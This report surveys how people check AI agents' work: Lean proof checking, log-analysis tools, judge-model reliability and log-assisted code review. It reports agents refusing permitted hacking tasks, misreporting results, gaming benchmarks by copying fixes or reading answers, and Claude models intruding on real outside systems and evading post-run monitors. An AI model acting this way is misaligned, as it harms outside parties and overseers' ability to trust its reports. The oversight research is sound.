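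The agents also used software to review their drafts. A sub-agent that saw only the finished document never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the criticisms that experts later made. But it mixed the most serious ones with many minor points, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both manuscripts were poor, so the experiment can't show whether this reviewer would have recognised a good one. An outside review service was more lenient and recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave that verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports, which is another reason to be wary of an agent's summary of the reviews it received.

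Two manuscripts are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Repeating one experiment with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced many of the same faults, so the first model and its harness are unlikely to be the only cause. Ordinary peer review would hide the author's identity, but it is less thorough. Kirgis and colleagues note that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS doesn't ask its reviewers to verify every line, and that two of its committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions when they judged the same papers.

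### What a proof checker guarantees

In mathematics, a computer can check the whole argument if it is written in a formal language. A proof checker tests whether each step follows, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions and earlier results. Lean, the checker most popular among mathematicians, is both a programming language and a proof assistant (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*), with a large library of checked mathematics called Mathlib. Its chief architect, de Moura (2026), stresses in *Lean* that users have to trust only a small core, the kernel, and can export a proof and check it independently. This relieves the "trust bottleneck" that the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes, which arises because no mathematician can personally verify every result.

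The bottleneck tightened sharply on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 722 papers by an internal model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the papers because of a sign error (a plus where a minus belongs, or the reverse), according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. By 10 October, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer had counted 14 more papers that had needed repairs, which they consider normal for new mathematics (*On mass-produced math*, 2026).

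About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. The three withdrawn papers did not. Lean is good at catching sign errors, because a step that depends on the wrong sign doesn't follow from the one before it.

### What a person still has to read

Lean tests a proof against a formal statement, and a person has to make sure that it is the right statement. Suppose Ana Ruiz had asked for a proof that her shop's original code handles free shipping correctly, and an agent had proved this:

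for every total t, if t > 50, then shipping(t) = 0

Lean would accept the proof, because the statement is true even of the faulty code. But the statement doesn't cover an order of exactly €50. Ruiz could notice this by reading one line, without reading the proof.

Xena's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a version for all natural numbers is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this version as a well-formed statement but would reject any proof of it. A false statement is therefore less dangerous than the shipping statement, which can be proved even though it is weaker than what Ruiz wanted.

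Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that have Lean code, Xena finds about 38 for which the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. One of these papers presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. For many of the other papers, nobody had systematically compared the formal and written statements by mid-November, although Xena gives no reason to expect mismatches.

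The effort depends on how many definitions the statement needs. One OpenAI paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, which is closely connected to the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros in a region where mathematicians had been unable to rule them out. Leech and colleagues report that the theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for error.

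The classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, is much harder to check. The company Axiom has used AI to produce a formal proof of it, and the theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At ten seconds per line, a specialist would need about 16 hours just to read them. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list. The author thinks the best evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that its system managed to prove it. This is reasonable evidence, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false, but it is weaker than reading the definitions.

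A proof's length matters far less to a human reader when a program such as Lean can check it. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines of code, and nobody has to read them if Lean accepts them. Someone still has to run the code, and Xena's author ran out of memory trying, succeeding only after Anthropic provided a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The author also ran the code in an isolated sandbox, because unfamiliar code from an AI could in principle delete files.

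Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* adds two checks from Xena's list, which are whether the proof uses only the stated axioms and whether a second kernel accepts it. Without the first, an agent could assume the theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. The second protects against faults in the checker, and Lean has had at least one bug of this kind. Artificial Wasteland applied all four checks to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. The proofs were sound and six kernels accepted every file, but 13 statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. Those statements were in ordinary language, which Lean doesn't check.

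A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports such a mismatch in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. An AI that translates a written argument into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still true. But a mathematician who wants to learn from the written argument or reuse part of it can't rely on the Lean check and has to examine the text.

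### The artifacts compared

| Work | Artifact | Who or what checks it | What remains for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | Formulas, with the cells they read and fill | The user, during the work or afterwards | Does each formula express the right rule? |
| Research paper | Manuscript, code and data | Experts read the paper, a computer can rerun the code | Did the agent use a sound method, and do the conclusions follow? |
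| Mathematical proof | Formal statement and proof | Proof checker | Does the formal statement express the intended theorem? |

Research papers need the most human review, because neither the manuscript nor a successful rerun shows whether the agent worked soundly. The biologists found the single-fly shortcut by reconstructing the agent's steps, and the CRUX researchers found the five misreported results in the logs. Reviewers of such work still need a way to search a record that is too long to read.

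## Can software make long logs usable?

A reviewer needs only a few lines of an agent's log to check whether the agent really ran its tests or where it got a number, but those lines are hard to find. Software can narrow the search by storing the log in a structured form, looking for patterns, labelling passages or drawing the run as a diagram. This leaves the reviewer far less to read, but much of the software relies on a language model, so the reviewer has to trust labels that may be wrong.

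### Recording each step as an event

A program can search a plain text log for words, but it can't easily tell a command from a remark about that command. Structured recording solves this by storing each step as a separate event with a type, a time and a parent (the event that started it).

OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, has conventions for recording AI agents in this way. They define names for common types of event, such as a call to a model or the execution of a tool, and for details such as the number of tokens. Programs from different makers can then read the same logs. Recording the text of prompts and replies is optional, partly because it may contain private data, so a log that follows the standard can still lack what a reviewer needs. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for testing models, also stores runs as structured events, together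 with the task, the settings and the score.

In such a form, the first two rounds of the online shop agent's run might look like this:

| Event | Type | Parent | Start | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent run | None | 0 s | Fix free shipping at €50 |
| 2 | Model call | 1 | 0 s | 850 tokens read, 40 written |
| 3 | Tool call | 1 | 3 s | Search for `total > 50`: matches in `cart.py` and `invoice.py` |
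| 4 | Model call | 1 | 4 s | 930 tokens read, 60 written |
| 5 | Tool call | 1 | 7 s | Edit `cart.py` |

A program can now list every file that a search found but the agent never edited. For this run the list has one entry, `invoice.py`, which contains the remaining bug. In a large project the same query would also return many files that needed no change, but the list would still be much shorter than the log.

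The record has to include what the agent was told as well as what it did. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, point out that an agent's instructions can come from the test, the harness and the model's provider. A reviewer needs all of these instructions to decide whether an agent cheated.

### Searching and labelling many logs

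Docent, a tool from the research lab Transluce, helps users explore large collections of logs. The user asks a question in ordinary language, such as where agents ignored an error message. A language model looks for matching passages, and Docent groups similar ones to show which problems recur. The results can be surprising. In AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark", which could reveal to the model that it was being tested. According to Dubois and colleagues, this was noticed only later.

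Inspect Scout, an open-source library that Meridian Labs developed with the UK institute, checks every log in a collection with small programs called scanners. Some scanners use fixed rules to extract facts, such as error messages or token counts. Others send the log to a judge model with a question and a list of permitted answers.

Dubois and colleagues show how to build a scanner of the second kind. They had given agents 40 hacking exercises, and the agents did unexpectedly badly. The researchers read some of the low-scoring logs and found that agents had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few more refusals, but it missed others because models phrase them in many ways. They therefore defined four labels for a judge model:

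- No refusal: the agent earnestly tries to solve the task.
- Partial refusal: the agent shows some refusal but makes meaningful progress.
- Indirect refusal: the agent avoids the task without openly refusing.
- Critical refusal: the agent keeps refusing and never attempts the task.

The judge had to see the whole log, because an agent may refuse at first and comply later. The researchers tried the scanner on ten logs, then on ten more, and noticed that the judge sometimes continued the hacking exercise instead of grading it, so they revised the prompt to prevent this. They also recommend making the judge cite the messages that support its label, because judges sometimes report content that isn't in the log.

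A scanner can check a log against the agent's own instructions. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from an agent's prompt and checks whether the agent followed them. In 424 logs of simulated customer service, it found rule violations that the test scores did not reflect.

### Drawing a run as a graph

Graphectory Viewer, by Jyu and colleagues, draws a coding agent's run as a graph. A program splits the log into commands and labels each as locating the bug, changing the code, checking the change or general work. The label depends on context, so a test run counts as locating the bug if it comes before the first edit and as checking the change if it comes after. A repeated action appears as a single node with all its steps attached, and arrows show the order.

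In one run, an agent wrote a script to reproduce a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, ran it, changed the code and ran the script again. The node for running the script has two colours, one for locating and one for checking, so a reader can see that the agent ran the same check before and after its fix.

Across 3,973 logs, the tool turns an average of 35,664 lines into about 35 nodes. Merging repeated actions shrinks the graph by only 14.7% on average. Most of the reduction comes from hiding the text of each action until the reader clicks on its node. The graph is therefore an index to the log, and a reader still has to open the original text to check an action.

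Five people tested the viewer on sets of 25 logs. They had ten minutes to answer five questions, such as which log contained a command repeated at least 20 times. They gave 2 correct answers out of 25 with an ordinary text viewer and 21 out of 25 with the graph. However, everyone used the text viewer first, and the questions suited a visual display. A short program could have answered several of them exactly. The study shows that a graph helps people find things in a log, but it didn't test whether a graph helps them judge the work, because no question was about whether the agent's fix was right.

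### How Transect builds a report

Transect, which Pilditch and colleagues released in October 2026, combines several of these techniques. It's built on Inspect Scout and turns the log of one long run into an interactive report, in five stages:

1. **Ingest.** Transect converts the log to a common format and numbers the model's outputs in order. Each numbered output is a turn, and everything else in the report refers to these numbers.
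2. **Select.** The user chooses a task and one or more attempts at it. If the user doesn't specify an attempt, Transect takes the earliest successful one, so someone who is investigating failures has to change this setting.
3. **Scan.** Rule-based scanners extract recorded facts, such as token use, messages from people and the points at which the harness condensed the agent's history. Judge models label what the agent was doing.
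4. **Store.** Transect saves the results in tables, including each judge's individual answers.
5. **Render.** It draws a timeline with the labels, token use, sub-agents and other events above one another. From any label, the reader can open the turns it refers to.

Before the scan, the analyst lists and defines the permitted labels. For research runs, for example, "research engineering" means implementing, running or monitoring work that the agent has already specified, and "debugging" means dealing with broken code. The built-in scanners always include a label for activities that fit none of the others. Using the same labels for every run of the same kind makes the runs comparable, and choosing them beforehand makes it harder for an analyst to pick labels that suit a conclusion.

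The links back to the log matter because a label may be based on only part of the work. The built-in scanner for phases of work gives the judge excerpts of at most 300 characters from a message, and some turns take their label from a neighbouring turn. The label on a sub-agent normally describes the task it received, which may differ from what it did. For example, a sub-agent assigned to survey the literature would still appear under literature if it spent its time fixing code.

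### What Transect showed about one research run

Pilditch and colleagues tried Transect on the 13-million-token run that produced one of the CRUX manuscripts. The main agent made 554 tool calls and left most of the work to its sub-agents. A judge model read the full text of each of the main agent's 580 outputs, along with up to three outputs on either side, and assigned each output one label.

The timeline starts with a long stretch of setting up and debugging, during which a human operator often stepped in to sort out permissions. Most of the early reading of literature comes after that. In the middle, the agent alternates between building a benchmark, running methods on it and trying to disprove its own claims. The last part is mostly writing and reviewing the manuscript. The token counts show how uneven this was:

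| Activity | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Reviewing its own manuscript | 7.8 million |
| Writing the manuscript | 2.9 million |
| Engineering unrelated to the research | 2.2 million |
| Developing ideas for a solution | 22,000 |
| All activities | 14.5 million |

The total exceeds 13 million because it includes new text that the models read. Writing and reviewing used about three quarters of the tokens, and developing ideas used less than 0.2%. Some thinking about solutions may have had other labels, but the difference is too large for moderate labelling errors to explain. Such errors could easily change a smaller finding, such as the count of only two outputs labelled as forming hypotheses.

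The analysis also gives a reviewer specific things to check. Pilditch and colleagues looked up the manuscript's 46 references in three public registries. They verified 20, found only a matching title for 8 and could not confirm 18. They could not confirm 4 of the 69 references in the unpublished paper that human researchers had written on the same question. A missing entry doesn't prove that the agent invented the reference, but 18 references are few enough for a reviewer to check, and identifying them took no judgement about what the agent was doing.

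Two thirds of the 922 recorded links between sessions involved files in the manuscript's folder. In one case, a sub-agent had instructions to address five major and four minor criticisms, and the log shows that it opened the review containing them. A reader can go from there to the sub-agent's edits to check whether it addressed the criticisms, since opening the review doesn't prove that it did.

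All of this describes one run. Pilditch and colleagues have not measured whether reviewers find more errors or finish sooner with Transect. Pista's users understood the agent's work better but produced spreadsheets that were hardly more correct, which is a reason to test whether Transect helps before assuming it does.

### Problems that scores had hidden

Log analysis has already found problems in tests of agents, where a score usually records only whether the final answer was right. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) analysed 6,390 logs from its own safety tests and found refusals and faulty tools. One model submitted a refusal as its answer in roughly 30% of its tasks, according to *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026).

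The Holistic Agent Leaderboard collected 21,730 runs by nine models on nine benchmarks. According to Mohl and colleagues, its researchers used Docent to find badly designed prompts in the AssistantBench benchmark and a bug that leaked data to one agent. Kirgis and colleagues report that some web-browsing agents in the project visited the site where the benchmark's data was stored. Some customer-service agents refunded or charged more than double the correct amount. A pass rate counts such a refund the same as any other failure, although the difference would matter a great deal to a company.

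Kirgis and colleagues also used Docent to examine τ-Bench Airline, in which agents deal with simulated airline customers. They first looked for tasks that almost no agent passed and that better agents failed more often. Two judge models then read the logs and the official answers, but not the scores, and assessed whether each result should have counted as correct. The researchers checked every case by hand and found errors in 25 of the 50 tasks: nine had answers that contradicted the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors.

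Without those tasks, the average share of tasks that agents passed five times out of five rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. These figures imply that agents passed under 2% of the faulty tasks that consistently, so removing them was bound to raise the average. The increase shows that results on half of the benchmark mostly reflected mistakes in the tasks. Another team had independently found many of the same mistakes. How agents would do on repaired versions remains unknown from this result.

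For their own study, from July 2026, Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of flaw and ran them on logs from several benchmarks. They confirmed problems in five. Two of their examples would also matter to someone reviewing ordinary work:

- In CORE-Bench, agents rerun the code behind published research. One task required an agent to run three scripts and report the labels of two lines in the resulting plot. The agent opened the plotting script, where the labels were written, and answered without running the scripts.
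- In SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched a project's Git history while fixing a bug in the web framework Django. It found the later commit in which programmers had fixed the same bug and copied the patch, including its comments.

Both results would pass a check of the final answer. The second would also look excellent as a diff, because experienced programmers had written it. Only the log shows that the agent copied an existing fix instead of writing its own. Copying might be sensible in a real project, but in a test it is no evidence that the agent can fix bugs.

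### How Anthropic found its models' intrusions

A log is useful only if somebody searches it in time. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models broke into the real systems of outside organisations. The models were doing hacking exercises against fictional companies. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

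The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the exercises noticed. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, which prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own runs. It began on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by 24 July. The two organisations it had managed to reach hadn't detected the intrusions either. Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed the logs more thoroughly.

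In a September assessment, Anthropic reported that the quick search had relied on an agent and had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff came across these runs in August, while collecting logs for an investigation by METR, and found a fourth intrusion that had gone unnoticed since January.

Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million logs in two stages. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million logs, or about 2%, which Claude reviewed in the second. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is a sensible way to search that many logs, but Claude reviews only the logs that the first stage flags, so the search would miss an incident in any other log.

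Finding the incidents took much less time than explaining them. In July, Anthropic said the models believed they were in a simulation, a claim based largely on their written reasoning. Its researchers then restarted the models from points in the logs and changed the evidence the models saw. Claude Mythos 5, which had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, mostly carried on even when there were clearer signs that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In September, Anthropic wrote that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". It now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the faulty set-up.

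The company also tested new monitors that, after a run, check the model's reasoning for reckless behaviour. They caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because its argument that the internet was simulated misled them too. People in the Microsoft studies made a similar mistake when they accepted a wrong answer because the agent's approach seemed sensible. A judge that also considers the tool calls without the agent's commentary might be harder to mislead.

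Even a perfect log search can't undo an intrusion that has already happened. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that runs during a test. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### How reliable are judge models?

The main objection to this kind of software is that a judge's labels are also the output of a language model, and usually nobody has checked them. The labels also depend on the analyst's choices, such as which judge and definitions to use and whether to label single messages or whole runs. Pilditch and colleagues warn that many individually defensible choices can add up to a result nobody can reproduce. Their own count of hypotheses, for example, depends on allowing only one label per output.

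If a second model has to check the judge, a third may need to check the second, and so on. Kirgis and colleagues reply that the judge's job is easier than the agent's, because the judge looks for one kind of behaviour in a finished text, while the agent has to act coherently over thousands of steps. They also argue that even imperfect labels add information to a score, and cost less than running more tests.

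Results from Mohl and colleagues show that how well this works depends on the question. They compared two judges with human reviewers on logs they had not used to develop the scanners. Recall is the share of flawed logs that the judge flagged, and precision is the share of flagged logs that the reviewers considered flawed.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 recall | GPT-5.4 precision | Sonnet 4.6 recall | Sonnet 4.6 precision |
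|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task can be passed by guessing | 93% | 62% | 44% | 69% |
| Agent had access to the answer | 70% | 39% | 42% | 62% |
| Required answer format is unclear | 25% | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| Tools did not work | 74% | 16% | 17% | 12% |

GPT-5.4 was good at finding tasks open to guessing. When it flagged broken tools, about five in six flags were false alarms, and Sonnet missed most of the real cases. Commands often fail during normal runs, so a judge needs to know how the benchmark should work to tell which failures matter. In CORE-Bench, for example, installing missing software is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported it as a fault.

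These figures are rough, because there were few confirmed flaws, which makes the margins of error wide, and because the reviewers could see the judges' output, which may have influenced them. But Mohl and colleagues did not systematically try to optimize the scanners, and newer models may do better. For now, the results support using a judge to choose which logs a person should read, but not to certify that the rest are free of problems.

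### Why agreement is not accuracy

A common way to make labels more reliable is to run the same judge several times and take the majority answer. If a judge is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of five answers will be right about 94% of the time. But if the judge misinterprets the task, it will probably give the same wrong answer all five times.

In the research run, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each of the 580 outputs five times and gave 474 of them (82%) the same research label every time. The labels are therefore fairly stable, but it is unclear how many are right because there are no human labels to compare them with.

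Mohl and colleagues tested a scanner that graded each log from 0 to 3 for access to the answer. GPT-5.4's grades agreed across repeated runs at a kappa of 0.74 but agreed with human reviewers' grades at only 0.50, so a reader who saw only the first figure would overestimate the scanner.

In a simulated shop, a customer asked which order contained a tablet, and the customer service agent gave the order number. GPT-5.4 mistakenly reported a serious leak of hidden information. The researchers had shown GPT-5.4 no conversations of this kind while developing the scanner, and asking it again might well have produced the same answer. Sonnet 4.6 recognised that the customer relied on the agent for order numbers and reported no problem.

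Using several models can expose such mistakes. In the development logs, GPT-5.4's flags for access to the answer had a precision of 49% and Sonnet's had 52%. Averaging the two grades and rounding down raised precision to 79%, with little loss of recall. On the test logs, however, the combination reached only 64%, against 62% for Sonnet alone. Models can also share a mistake. Both judges wrongly flagged almost all the logs from CVE-Bench, a set of hacking tasks, probably because the aim of those tasks is to find forbidden information.

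Transect also warns the user when a judge's repeated answers agree less than 80% or more than 95% of the time. Very high agreement may mean that the judge is reacting to a label's name and ignoring its definition. To test for this, the user can replace the names with neutral codes, keep the definitions and see whether the judge still chooses the same labels. If it does, the names probably didn't cause the high agreement, but the labels could still be wrong.

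Measuring a judge's accuracy requires an independent reference, usually human labels. Dubois and colleagues recommend that people label the logs without knowing the judge's answers. The sample should include logs the judge did not flag, so that reviewers can find what it missed. Human labels also contain errors, and reviewers in Mohl and colleagues' study often had reasonable disagreements about what counted as a flaw. A precise accuracy figure for the judge means little when experts can't agree on the labels.

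Building the reference also takes a lot of reading. Mohl and colleagues estimate that measuring recall to within about 8.5 percentage points takes around 100 confirmed cases. If one log in ten has the problem, people would have to read about 1,000 logs to find that many.

Recall matters most when a scanner finds nothing. Suppose a share p of all logs has a certain flaw, and the scanner's recall is r. The chance that it flags none of the flawed logs among n logs picked at random is

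(1 − p × r)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of logs have the flaw, a team needs to check enough logs that, if 5% were flawed, the scanner would have less than a 5% chance of flagging nothing. With perfect recall, 59 unflagged logs are enough. With 50% recall the team needs 119, and with the 17% that Sonnet achieved for broken tools it needs 351. A team that wrongly assumed perfect recall would stop after 59 unflagged logs, but a scanner with 17% recall would flag nothing in 59 logs about 60% of the time even if 5% of logs were flawed.

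## Does a code reviewer do better with the agent's log beside the diff?

Someone reviewing an agent's code normally has the diff and the rest of the project. The log could add useful leads, such as an assumption the agent never tested, but searching it takes time. Luo and colleagues published an experiment in November 2026 on whether the log helps, but their reviewers were AI agents, so the results don't show whether people would benefit too.

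### How the experiment worked

The experiment needed code, the log of the run that produced it, and a list of problems that a good reviewer should raise. Luo and colleagues first looked at public projects that keep their agents' logs, but people had written few review comments on the agents' changes, so they used DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long programming tasks from 91 open-source projects. Each task comes with a reference solution that the agents can't see. Three coding set-ups each did every task once: GPT-5.5 in Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in GitHub's Copilot. This produced 339 implementations, each with its log.

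GPT-5.6 Sol compared each of the agent's implementations with the reference solution and listed the problems as review comments. It wrote 882 of these reference comments, or 2.6 per implementation. The researchers had tested the method with GPT-5.5 on 100 pull requests that programmers had revised after a review. The model received the user's request and both versions of the code, but not the human reviewers' 126 comments, and reproduced an average of 81% of them. That task was easier because the programmers had made their revisions after those comments. A DeepSWE solution may differ from the agent's code only because its author chose another valid design, so some of the 882 comments may not describe real problems.

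GPT-5.6 Sol then reviewed every implementation in two harnesses, Codex and Copilot, which makes six combinations of coding set-up and reviewer. The reviewer could always see the diff and search the project. In some reviews it had only these, and in others it could also open the full log. Four further methods used the log in a more selective way:

- **Messages:** the reviewer gets the user's request and everything the agent wrote, without the tool calls and their results.
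- **Notes:** the reviewer goes through the log before the code and notes whatever seems useful.
- **Map:** before looking at the code, the reviewer turns the log into a list of questions. Each question cites the log entries behind it and names a place in the code, a case that might break it and a test to run.
- **Code first:** the reviewer forms a view of the code and then uses the log to challenge that view.

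### What the reviewers found

Recall here is the share of the reference comments that a review also raised. The table gives average recall over the six combinations and the range of their median times and costs.

| Material | Recall, all comments | Recall, comments that explain a failed task | Time per review (minutes) | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 23.0% | 22.9% | 1.9–2.4 | $0.36–0.56 |
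| Full log | 25.9% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Messages | 29.0% | 30.8% | 1.9–2.9 | $0.45–0.60 |
| Notes | 27.8% | 31.7% | 2.2–3.4 | $0.60–0.91 |
| Map | 30.4% | 40.4% | 3.2–7.1 | $1.13–2.06 |
| Code first | 27.1% | 32.5% | 2.6–4.1 | $0.71–1.06 |

Access to the full log helped slightly in four of the six combinations. In the other two, where GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the code, recall fell by one comment in one case and two in the other, out of 185, which could easily be chance. The reviewers opened only about a tenth of the log's text, so they may have missed much of what was useful in it.

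Reviewers did better with the agent's messages alone than with the full log, although the log contains the same messages. The messages are only self-reports, but they are short and show a reviewer which claims to test. Reviews with messages took little more time than reviews of the diff alone. In two of the six combinations, they used fewer input tokens (271,000 against 344,000 for GPT-5.5's code in Codex, and 351,000 against 362,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol's).

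The map had the highest recall but needed roughly three to six times as many input tokens as the diff alone. Its small lead over messages is uncertain, because the two tied at 36.7% when Luo and colleagues ran all the methods three times on GPT-5.5's code in Copilot. In those runs, the full log reached 34.7% and the diff alone 27.1%.

The map's advantage was larger for comments that explained why an implementation had failed DeepSWE's tests. But there were only 51 such comments, an average of 17 per coding set-up, so a single comment changes a typical result by about six percentage points.

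Reviewers wrote a similar number of comments with each method, so the better methods' advantage didn't come from volume. Across the six combinations, they wrote 1,945 comments with the diff alone, 1,994 with the map and 1,890 with messages.

### How a remark in the log exposed a bug

One task concerned cattrs, a Python library that converts plain data into typed objects. Programmers can register a hook, a function for cattrs to call whenever it builds an object of a certain type. The user asked for a new kind of conversion that keeps the valid fields when others fail. Early in its run, GPT-5.5 wrote that it would build this as a path separate from the existing one, and that registered hooks would still work.

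This told the reviewing agent what to test. It registered a hook for a type called `Inner` that ignores its input and always returns 999, then converted the same data in both ways:

```
existing path:  {"x": "1"}  →  Inner(999)   hook called
new path:       {"x": "1"}  →  Inner(1)     hook ignored
```

The new path had converted the text "1" to the number 1 without calling the hook. An ordinary test would have passed, because 1 is the right answer when nobody has registered a hook. The agent's remark suggested the test that revealed the bug. A reviewer with only the diff could have found the bug too, but would first have had to think of hooks.

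In another task, the clue was a failed test in the log. The agent was adding a setting to FastAPI, a library for building web services in which one group of pages can contain another. The setting can be on, off or unspecified, and an unspecified group should follow the group that contains it. A test of which setting takes priority had failed, and all 11 tests passed after a repair. The map therefore included the question of whether the repaired rule also held for groups nested several levels deep. The rule failed there because the code changed "unspecified" to "off" each time it copied pages from one group to the next, so switching the setting on at the outermost level had no effect.

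A reviewer who reads only the messages won't see test output like this unless the agent mentions it. They would also miss the best clue in the online shop example, the search result that listed `invoice.py`.

### What the diff still found, and what remains uncertain

In all six combinations, reviews of the diff alone found problems that the map missed. For GPT-5.5's code in Codex, both methods found 71 of the 355 reference comments, the map found 58 that the diff review missed, and the diff review found 28 that the map missed. Together they found 157, or 44%, compared with 36% for the map alone. Two runs of the same method would also differ somewhat, so part of this gain comes from reviewing twice. Still, a team that gives its reviewing agent the log has good reason to run a second review without it, especially when both cost about $2 in total.

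The size of the log's benefit is less certain than the table suggests, because only the reviewers with the log saw the user's request, which begins every log. Some of their gain may come from knowing what the user wanted, which a reviewer can usually learn from the pull request or the original issue. They did use more than the request, since nearly all the questions in the maps cited later parts of the log. A fairer comparison would give every reviewer the request.

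Reviewers with the map also did more work, and a diff-only reviewer allowed the same amount of work might have found more. Extra work is a less likely explanation for the gain from messages, because reviewing with them took about as much work as reviewing the diff alone.

GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the list of reference comments, reviewed the code and decided which review comments matched the list. Any kind of problem it can't recognise would be missing from both the list and the reviews. Luo and colleagues didn't measure how many of the reviewers' comments were wrong, because a comment that matches nothing on the list may still be valid. So the log could have caused more false alarms without affecting the results.

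People may also use a log differently. In the Microsoft studies, they often accepted a wrong result because the agent's approach looked sensible. A list of questions to test might prevent this mistake better than an account of what the agent did, but this experiment didn't try it with people.

### Tying logs to commits

A reviewer can use the log only if someone has saved it and the commit points to it. GitHub's Copilot links to its log in the commit message, but few public projects store logs themselves. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) reports an April 2026 search of GitHub for logs exported with SpecStory, a tool that saves agents' conversations as text files. The search found 14,789 logs in 1,441 repositories.

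Entire is a tool that saves logs automatically. When a programmer or agent commits, it stores the log as a "checkpoint" and adds a line with its ID to the commit message, as Entire's *Checkpoints* explains:

```
Entire-Checkpoint: a3b2c4d5e6f7
```

The checkpoint is stored outside the project's working branches, in the same repository or a separate one. According to *The Entire CLI* (Scarlett, 2026), it also records which lines of code came from the agent and which from a person. Because the checkpoint's ID is in the commit message, the link can survive when programmers combine or reorder commits. But GitLab by default drops the line with the ID when it squashes commits during a merge, so teams using GitLab need to change a setting to keep it.

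Scarlett suggests that reviewers begin with the prompt and the main decisions before deciding which code to read closely. The experiment slightly supports this order, since reviewers who built a map or took notes before seeing the code did a little better than those who began with the code.

Other tools use Git's notes, which attach text to a commit without changing it:

- Git AI records which agent session wrote each line and links to the log, which it keeps outside Git.
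- *git-memento* stores a cleaned-up copy of the whole conversation in the note.
- Agent Note stores the conversation and the list of changed files, and produces a report for people and AI tools reviewing the pull request.

Notes are easy to overlook, because Git doesn't download them with a project unless the user asks. A note also belongs to one commit, so it would stay with the old version when a programmer replaces that commit. Git AI therefore copies its notes to the new version.

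Zed, which makes a code editor, has gone further with DeltaDB, a version control system that records every edit between commits beside the message that led to it (*Software Is Made Between Commits*, 2026). A programmer can start from any line of code and open the conversation that produced it. In *Building fine-grained version control for agents with Rust and Durable Objects*, Scandurra (2026) adds that the programmer can then ask the agent or person who wrote the line why it looks that way.

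Zed released a test version of Delta, a programming environment built on DeltaDB, in September 2026. *Replacing Pull Requests with Delta* (Sobo, 2026) reports that Zed had turned off pull requests for Delta's own code the week before, and that 33 people had since merged 570 changes. Reviewers there work in a separate copy of the files and have access to the original agent's context. By December, Delta could also run Anthropic's Claude Agent, according to *The Diff* (Lyons, 2026).

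Zed's experience shows that a team can work quickly without pull requests, but not that its reviewers catch more errors. The original agent's explanation of its code is just another self-report.

A much simpler option is to keep a short note instead of the log. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes standard lines in the commit message that describe how the programmer used AI. Reviewers could use them to decide what to look for, since people and AI make different kinds of mistakes.

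### How much agent-written code reaches a commit

Linked logs also let researchers compare what agents write with what people keep. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions from 707 public repositories whose developers use Entire. They replayed each agent's edits in order and traced every line to the commit. Of the lines the agents wrote, 59.4% survived into a commit, and people deleted about 30% before committing. Excluding lines the agents later rewrote themselves, 65.4% survived.

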